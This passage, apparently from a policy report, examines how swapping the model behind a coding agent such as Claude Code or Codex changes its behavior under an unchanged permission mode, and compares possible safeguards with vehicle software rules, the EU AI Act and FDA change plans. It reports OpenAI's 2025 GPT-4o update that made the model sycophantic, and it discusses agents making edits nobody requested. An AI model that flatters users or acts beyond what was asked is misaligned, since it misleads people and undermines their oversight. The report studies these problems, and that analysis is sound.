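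OpenAI's Codex also uses a recommended model if the user doesn't name one. Users couldn't change that default for tasks run in OpenAI's cloud as of spring 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex Models*. In April 2026, OpenAI removed six models from Codex for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account. *The April 2026 Model Deprecation Wave* (Vaughan, 2026) warned that settings files naming those models would either fail or silently fall back to a default the user hadn't picked.

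### Pinned versions and retirement dates

A user can avoid this by pinning a version, which means selecting a name that always refers to the same model. In Claude Code, "claude-opus-5-5" is a pinned version and "opus" is an alias.

A model's name doesn't always show whether the model behind it can change. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) states that OpenAI will regularly update the model behind "GPT-5-Codex", even though the name looks like it refers to one specific model. OpenAI used to put dates in many version names, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", so a changed date meant a changed model. The forum post *Introducing GPT-5.6 series* points out that the GPT-5.6 names have no date. Undated names are not necessarily less stable, but users have to rely on the provider's description of them.

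Company-wide controls can be ambiguous in the same way. An administrator who tests Opus 5 and then allows "claude-opus-5" in Claude Code also allows later, untested releases whose names begin with that string, including Opus 5.5, unless the administrator uses the exact-match setting that Anthropic has since added.

Pinned model versions eventually stop working because providers retire old models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, after which requests to the old model fail. Anthropic announced Sonnet 4.5's retirement on September 30, 2026 and retired the model on November 30. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants such as those for Codex, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. It may retire preview models after as little as two weeks.

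The dates can also depend on how the user signs in. In August 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex for people using a ChatGPT account but kept it for those using an API key, which connects a program directly to OpenAI's models. OpenAI told customers that before the cutoff they should update any custom agents and scheduled tasks that named the old model. An agent that runs unattended every night is probably the easiest to forget.

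Pinning gives a team time to test the next model, but it also combines several small changes into one large one. A team that pinned Sonnet 4.5 and followed Anthropic's recommendation went straight to Sonnet 5.5, skipping Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. The jump also changed which modes were available, since auto mode doesn't support Sonnet 4.5. Once the old model is retired, the team can't rerun it to check whether a problem is new. Anthropic lists the loss of comparative research among the downsides of retiring models.

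### What a permission mode leaves to the model

A permission mode limits the types of action a model can take. In accept-edits mode, the harness lets the model edit any ordinary file in the working folder. The mode doesn't specify which files to edit, how many, in what order, or whether to check with the user partway through. Those choices are left to the model, so two models can behave very differently without either breaking a rule.

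The number of actions matters because permission modes mostly apply to actions one at a time. A user who lets an agent edit files without asking may expect five edits, but the same permission also allows five hundred.

The model also decides when to stop, except where the harness forces it to. Claude Code stops and waits for the user's answer if the model proposes something the permission mode doesn't allow, such as an unapproved network command. If the model is unsure what the user wants, it can ask or guess. A model that guesses well will interrupt less, which most users would welcome, but they will also learn about its guesses later.

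Suppose a programmer wants to replace an outdated date-handling library that appears in 180 files. She uses accept-edits mode and has also approved the command that runs the project's tests, since that mode doesn't cover it. She gives the same instruction to an older model and, a few months later on a similar project, to its successor. The numbers are invented:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
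| Files edited before it stops | 4 | 180 |
| Time before it stops | 6 minutes | 3 hours |
| Reason for stopping | Asks whether the first edits look right | Has finished, and all tests pass |
| Chance of a mistake in each file | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance of at least one mistake before it stops | About 8% | About 59% |
| Permission prompts | None | None |
| Permission mode | Accept edits | Accept edits |

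The newer model is four times as reliable per file, but its first pause is much more likely to come after a mistake. The tests may not catch that mistake. For example, if the old library used local time and the new one uses London time, the tests will pass on a server in London, but customers in Chicago will get their invoices on the wrong day.

The newer model may still be the better choice. The older one would need 45 rounds to finish the job and would make 3.6 mistakes on average, against 0.9 for the newer one. If the programmer caught none of the newer model's mistakes, she would have to catch three quarters of the older model's between rounds to end up with as few. She might manage that with four files at a time, but by the thirtieth round she might be approving them without reading them.

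Her job has changed even though the permission mode is the same. She used to supervise the older model's work as it happened, but with the newer model she either inspects 180 changed files at the end or trusts the tests. If she goes to lunch expecting the agent to stop and ask her a question, she may return to find that it has finished the migration without exceeding its permissions.

Google Cloud writes that Opus 4.8 runs independently for longer than earlier Opus models and keeps working for hours. Anthropic advises users of its Fable models to describe the outcome they want rather than the steps, and to drop reminders to check the work, because these models check more often without being told. Instructions that a user refined for months on an older model may therefore be out of date.

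Newer models don't always run longer, though. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. GitHub (2026) found that Astra took fewer steps on long coding tasks than earlier OpenAI models. A user who judges by running time alone could mistake a more capable model for a more cautious one.

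### Evidence that behavior changes with the model

The best-known early evidence predates today's agents. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. The share of programming answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%.

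The second result is less alarming than it looks, because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which kept the code from running as written. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that the study showed a change in behavior rather than a loss of ability. They were right about the code, but a program that ran GPT-4's answers directly would still have broken. Agents rely heavily on passing a model's output to other software in this way.

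In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Its name didn't change either time. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update.

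In this case, OpenAI could compare the versions directly and still made the wrong decision. The new version did better on what OpenAI measured. A developer would make the equivalent mistake with an agent by measuring how many tasks it completes but not how often it edits files that nobody asked it to touch.

Codex provides more direct evidence about agents. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, it compared the model with GPT-5 on its own employees' requests, sorted by how many tokens (small pieces of text) the model generated. In the lightest tenth, GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5, and in the heaviest tenth it spent about twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. In trials, it had worked alone for more than seven hours on large tasks. OpenAI chose these figures to promote a product, and its employees are not typical users. But the figures suggest that an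 average would hide much of the change, since the new model did less on easy requests and more on hard ones. A user who tried it only on a few small jobs would have misjudged how it would handle a large one.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), an independent study by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, tested agents built on 14 models with two sets of tasks. Its measures included whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task and whether it copes with small changes in wording. The models' abilities had grown a good deal, but their reliability had improved only slightly. So a new model that completes more tasks may be nearly as unpredictable as the old one. One successful trial after a model change is therefore weak evidence that the agent is reliable, just as one run around a test track is weak evidence that a Tesla is.

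### When the model stays the same

A change to another part can also make an agent better or worse, and the user usually can't tell which part was responsible.

In August and early September 2025, many people complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models. One fault sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change to load balancing, 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

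Pinning the model version gave no protection because Anthropic hadn't replaced the model. The faults also overlapped and affected people differently, so the complaints looked contradictory. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An agent that recovers may still finish the task but take more steps, which gives it more chances to do something unwanted.

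In spring 2026 people complained about Claude Code again, and this time the causes were mostly in the harness. Anthropic described three changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026):

| Change | Part affected | Introduced | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons before acting | Harness setting | March 4 | April 7 |
| A fault that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle | Harness | March 26 | April 10 |
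| An instruction to write less | System prompt | April 16 | April 20 |

The second fault made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, so a user could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had switched to a weaker model. The third shows that a few words can change how well an agent performs. In wider testing, the instruction to be brief lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%.

OpenAI's *Changelog* reports a similar case. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company fixed a fault in how it encoded images for them. The fix improved their results on visual tasks, including operating a computer, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to run their evaluations again. Anyone who had tested the models before the fix had results for a version no longer available under the same name.

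Providers often change several parts of an agent at once. OpenAI updated the Codex harness alongside GPT-6 Astra and reported that the two together completed tasks on a web-browsing test 1.9 times as fast as before. Customers want to know this combined effect, but it doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the model.

To separate the effect of a new model from that of a new harness, a tester would run the same tasks with all four combinations of old and new model and harness. If the agent makes 20 edits per task with both old parts, 60 with only the new model, 25 with only the new harness and 100 with both, then the model alone adds 40 edits, the harness alone adds 5, and the two together add 80, which is more than the sum of their separate effects. The tester would also have to keep the system prompt and the reasoning setting fixed. The reasoning setting is easy to overlook because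 Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Opus 4.8 to high.

Users can check which model Claude Code is using with the command "/status", according to Anthropic. If the agent's behavior has changed but the model hasn't, the cause is more likely to be the harness, the prompt, the servers or chance.

### Do longer runs come from new models or from growing trust?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works in a single turn, from the user's message until the agent stops. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

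Anthropic noticed that this growth was fairly smooth across model releases. If new models were the only cause, it should have jumped after each launch. Anthropic suggested that users were also trusting the agent more and giving it harder work, and that the product was improving.

The smooth curve is weaker evidence than it seems. People get a new model on different days, because which model an alias selects in Claude Code depends partly on the version of the program they have installed. If people update over several weeks, a sudden difference between two models will look like a gradual rise in the total. People may also need time to discover that a new model can handle longer tasks.

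The figures on users more directly support the idea of growing trust. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looked wrong. But Anthropic compared people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

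METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures what models can do when nobody interrupts them. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and more than ten for Opus 4.6 the following February, with a very wide margin of error.

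These numbers measure how long the work takes people, not how long the models run, and a model may finish five hours of human work in 20 minutes. By this measure, ability has grown quickly with each generation of models, and the people in Anthropic's study mostly asked for far less than the models could do. New models probably make longer runs possible, and users' trust then determines how many of those runs happen.

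A better test would follow the same people through a change of default model. When Pro customers moved from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5.5, those who stayed in accept-edits mode had the same permissions and nearly the same experience in the week before and the week after. If their longest turns doubled in length within days, trust is unlikely to be the reason. The harness version changed at the same time, so Anthropic would also need to compare them with people who installed the new version but had pinned their model.

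Since that study, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for new Claude Code users. This mode also nudges Claude to keep working rather than stop for clarifying questions. A rise in unsupervised work in late 2026 could therefore come from the default setting, even if the model hadn't changed and users trusted it no more than before.

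## Which vehicle rules for updates could apply to AI agents?

The vehicle rules on version identifiers and change notices would be easy to apply to AI agents. Under EU rules, a changed AI system may already need a new assessment, but this rarely applies to general-purpose agents such as Claude Code or Codex, because nobody was required to assess them for a particular purpose. Recalls are the hardest to copy because they depend on agreement on what counts as a defect.

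### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The Model S owner and the programmer in accept-edits mode have much the same problem. Each supervises a system whose developer replaces the part that makes decisions while the system's name and formal status stay the same. Their habits suit the older version, so the owner expects the car to brake at a certain distance, and the programmer expects the agent to ask a question after editing a few files.

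When a provider releases a new AI model, a programmer can often keep using the old one, try the new one on a spare copy of her project, and switch when she is ready, at least until the provider retires the old one, whereas a vehicle owner gets one version of the software and can't go back.

A company can also limit an agent in ways that no model update can undo. If it gives the agent a database password that only permits reading, the agent can't use that password to delete a record, even if an update makes it more likely to try. A driver has no such independent check, because Tesla can change how the car drives and how it monitors the driver in the same release. Permission modes protect users less than the password does, because the provider usually also supplies the harness and can change the modes or the model that reviews the agent's actions.

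Agents are also far cheaper to test. Suppose the old model edits a file it shouldn't in 2% of tasks, and a team wants an 80% chance of noticing if the new one does so in 4%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. It needs about 1,140 runs of each model:

2.8² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,140

That would cost about $2,300 at a dollar a run, and the team could do it in an afternoon by running many copies at once. Comparing crash rates between two versions of a car's software can take a large fleet a year of driving.

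When a team tests an updated agent, it learns only about the tasks it tried. A regulator can list the maneuvers that matter for a car because a car always drives, but the same agent might replace a date library on Monday and reorganize a customer database on Tuesday. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) identifies a related problem with permissions. People who grant an app permissions at installation assume its needs are already clear, but an agent often works out what it needs only during the task.

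### Levels and certificates for agents

Carmakers and regulators share a common scale in SAE International's levels, but AI agents have several competing scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes scales based on how well the agent performs tasks, the agent's role, and the user's role. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that without a standard scale, the same rules may apply to very different agents and be too strict for some and too weak for others.

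The scale most like SAE's comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user, and name each level after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
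| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs approval for something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off |

This scale could show a change in the user's role that a permission mode does not. In the date-library example, the programmer used accept-edits mode with both models. She was a consultant to the older model, which paused for her input on its first edits, but at most an approver for the newer one, which never paused for her input.

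Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts and tools, in a given environment. The developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, along with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher, and the body would run its own tests. The body could be a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.

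A new model, a new tool or a different environment could invalidate the certificate. The developer would then have to apply again, though Feng and colleagues suggest a faster procedure for minor updates. These rules would be stricter than UN Regulation 156, under which the carmaker first judges for itself whether an update affects an approval.

It would also be hard to review updates as quickly as they are released. An instruction telling Claude Code to write less was in place for only four days in April 2026, and a review would probably have taken longer. Exempting small changes would help, but this instruction was only a few words long and still lowered the agent's scores on one evaluation.

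The proposed test also has a problem, because it measures an agent's ability at least as much as its design. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as Level 5. Otherwise, the user gives it more and more help until it succeeds, and the help it needed determines the level. If a provider put a better model into an agent that asks for approval at every step, the agent might pass the test alone and count as Level 5, even though its user would still be approving every step.

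### What already exists

Agents already have partial counterparts to the main vehicle rules, though most are voluntary or apply only to certain uses:

| Rule for cars | Closest counterpart for agents | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Software identifier | Pinned model names and harness version numbers | Nobody in particular |
| Notice of what an update changes | Release notes, system cards and retirement notices | Mostly voluntary |
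| New assessment when old test results no longer apply | Reassessment under the EU AI Act, or a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Providers of "high-risk" systems in the EU, from December 2027 at the earliest, and makers of medical devices in the US |
| Incident reports | Reports of serious incidents in the EU, and companies' own accounts elsewhere | Providers of high-risk systems in the EU |
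| Remedy that owners can't reverse | The provider withdraws or replaces a model on its servers | The provider decides, though EU authorities can order a withdrawal |

### Identifiers and notices

A user can usually find out which model and which version of the harness an agent is running, but these don't identify its system prompt or tools. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), a proposal for agents that use other agents' services, gives each policy document a hash, a short string that is computed from the text and changes if even one character of the text does. A provider could use hashes to identify its system prompt and tools, and could publish the prompt's hash without revealing the prompt.

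But the hash would change with every corrected typo, so most users would soon ignore it. A car's RXSWIN has the opposite weakness, because it can stay the same through an update that surprises the driver. An agent could have both a hash for investigators and a second number that changes only when users should test the agent again. Producing them would take almost no computing, but the provider would have to decide which changes require a new number. Neither would have revealed the faults of August 2025, when Anthropic's servers mishandled requests to a model that hadn't changed.

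Developers already give several kinds of notice. With major new models, Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards that describe what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. They also publish release notes for their agents and normally announce a model's retirement weeks or months ahead. These documents are useful to a company planning a switch but less useful to the programmer, because a system card mainly describes the model and may not cover how it behaves in her harness and permission mode.

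She would probably learn more from how many files the new model typically edits before it stops and how often it asks a question, each compared with the old model. Providers could measure both, and OpenAI published similar figures for GPT-5-Codex.

Some users may get a new version before any notice appears. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, explains that providers often compare versions by randomly sending some users' requests to an updated model. Those users may have opted in. A provider could tell them each time they got the new version, but that might influence their opinion of it and spoil the comparison.

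### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the closest equivalent to type approval's rules on changed products. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems intended for listed purposes such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight.

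A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives changes of operating system or software architecture as examples. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment are not substantial modifications.

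CERRE gives the example of a retailer that uses a high-risk system to screen job applications. The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer one, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the first assessment anticipated, so CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice in how broadly they write that assessment. A provider could reasonably include a plan to adopt any later model that passes specified tests, but a plan to "improve the model from time to time" would make the rule on substantial modifications nearly worthless.

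Even when the rule applies, it is often weaker than type approval. For all the listed purposes except biometrics, providers carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside body, so a new assessment may only mean that the provider checks its own work again.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which was in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), the rules start on December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This gives providers of older systems a reason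 to describe their updates as minor, much as American recall law gives carmakers a reason to avoid the word "defect".

General-purpose agents mostly fall outside the rule. CERRE points out that they usually have no initial assessment to compare the changed version with. Replacing the model in a coding agent therefore wouldn't normally be a substantial modification, even if the agent behaved very differently afterwards. The makers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act.

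The rule can reach a company that builds a more specific tool on a general-purpose system. If the tool ranks job applicants, for example, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to deal with model changes it doesn't control. The original provider must help with documentation, known limitations and access for testing, but it can avoid this work by clearly specifying that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one.

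The rules are less clear when an employee asks a general assistant to compare two candidates, or when an agent with access to a company's files starts doing such work without anyone planning it. CERRE thinks the current wording suits deliberate decisions about a system's purpose better than purposes that emerge from an agent's own behavior. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 help companies decide whether a system is high-risk, as Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation in June.

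Assessing systems one at a time can also miss problems in how they interact. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for complications afterwards. The second system sets its alarm thresholds partly from the first one's risk scores. An update to the first system improves the scores for elderly patients and stays within its approved plan, but the alarms may become less reliable even though the second system hasn't changed. The same could happen when a second model reviews an agent's actions. If the provider replaces only the agent's model, the second model will be reviewing behavior that nobody tested it on.

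### Changes approved in advance

The FDA lets makers of medical devices that use AI get future changes approved along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can release those changes without another submission. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that the maker has to follow the plan exactly.

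Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease without surgery, has had an update under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The developers tested it only on patients whose data they had not used in training. No comparable published test supports Tesla's promise that FSD Beta version 11.3.1 "or later" contains the recall remedy.

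These plans are still uncommon. Of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The agency issued its final guidance only in December 2024, so the share may have grown since. The EU is considering similar plans for its medical device rules. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) welcome the idea but object that a maker can only include changes it already anticipates, which leaves out systems that keep adapting and agents that consult databases whose contents change.

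The FDA's rules apply to an agent only if it is a medical device, which broadly means a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so they don't cover Claude Code. They would cover a diagnostic agent that a company built on a commercial model, but the company would have difficulty writing a plan for future changes because it can't know what the model's provider will change next year. It could keep using a fixed version of the model, but only until the provider retires that version.

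A company could still write such a plan for its own use. Before adopting a new model, the programmer's employer might rerun a set of past tasks with both versions. It would switch only if, in each type of project, the new model completed at least as many tasks as the old one and made no more unrequested edits. Both models must be available during the comparison. Anthropic's 60 days' notice is enough for a team that already has its tests, but probably not for one that has yet to write them.

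### Incident reports and remedies

Incident reports would be easier to sort by version for AI agents than for cars. NHTSA had to ask Tesla which software each car was running, but a provider that runs a model on its own servers can record which version answered each request. The provider also knows how many requests each version handled, so it could calculate the incident rate for each version.

But the provider may not know that anything went wrong. If the new date library puts the wrong day on invoices, the programmer's employer will find out, but it has no obvious reason to tell Anthropic and may prefer not to share its code. A reporting rule could start with serious events, such as lost data or unauthorized payments, and require each report to include the model, harness version and permission mode.

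The EU will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but it won't require this of the provider of an ordinary coding agent. Anthropic's voluntary account of Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 gave the dates of each change and the part affected, which is close to what such a report should contain.

The EU can already order some AI agents recalled. Under the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act for most systems whose provider also develops the underlying general-purpose model. Claude Code and Codex fit that description. The AI Office can restrict such a system or have it withdrawn or recalled, but it does so to enforce the Act. American vehicle recall law goes further in one respect, because it also covers safety defects in cars that meet every specific standard. No comparable US statute defines a defect in an AI agent.

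Providers can impose a remedy quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days. But some users pin a version because they have tested it and rely on its behavior. If that version turns out to have a dangerous fault, the provider has to either break their systems or leave the fault in place. No provider can force a remedy on people who have downloaded a model and run it on their own computers.

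### Should a permission lapse when the model changes?

The programmer chose accept-edits mode while using the older model. When the model changes, her choice could expire, or the agent could ask her to confirm it.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) argues that an agent's permissions should depend on evidence about how it behaves, and that this evidence must apply to the system now in use. After Opus 5.5 replaces Opus 5, test results for Opus 5 are still accurate for that model, but they may no longer justify letting the agent act alone. Under this proposal, if a change affects some of the evidence, the permissions that relied on it don't automatically carry over, but the others do.

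Permissions can also change while an action is waiting. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order, but while the order is queued, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. Each approval carries a number identifying the set of permissions it was given under, so the system can reject the old order and have the agent apply again. The same check could apply to a coding agent that changes models halfway through a job.

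Shajari tested the design with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software follows its rules in that setting, but they don't show that it would prevent harm in others. The design also requires someone to record the evidence for each permission. A bank might do that for a trading agent, but few programmers would for an agent that works on a folder of code.

The main objection to asking users is that they will click "yes" without reading. Kadaboina recalls building a system at a consumer technology company that blocked people until they accepted new terms of service. The median user spent less than four seconds on that screen. This is only indirect evidence, because legal terms are duller than a message about one's own files. Feng and colleagues also list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem for agents whose users mainly give approval.

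The objection depends on how often users are asked to confirm a change. The default model for customers on Anthropic's Max plan changed twice between May and September 2026, and two requests in four months are unlikely to wear anyone out. Claude Code's version number rose by 126 over the same period, or about one a day, and asking users to confirm each of those changes would soon be useless.

Kadaboina suggests having the agents read the policies. When one agent uses another's service, its consent can expire if the service's policy or its own capabilities change, and it must then review the policy again clause by clause. This avoids a person's inattentive approval but relies instead on the agent's own account of what it has understood. That would be a poor way to renew the programmer's permissions, since the assurance would come from the new model itself.

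A confirmation would be most useful if it described how the new model behaves differently. "Opus 5.5 has replaced Opus 5. Continue?" gives the user no reason to refuse. If the message added that the new model usually finishes a job before asking anything, the user would probably still accept, but might also tell the model to stop after the first ten files.

It also makes sense to treat permissions differently depending on how much harm a mistake would do. Permission to read files and edit code under version control could carry over to the new model, because the user can undo a bad edit. Permission to delete records, spend money or release software to customers could lapse until someone has tested the new model or approved its first few actions.

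This would be awkward for agents that run unattended. If a permission lapses at 2 a.m., nobody is there to renew it and the nightly job stops. The team would have to pin the model version, test its successor before that version is retired, and renew the permission when switching.
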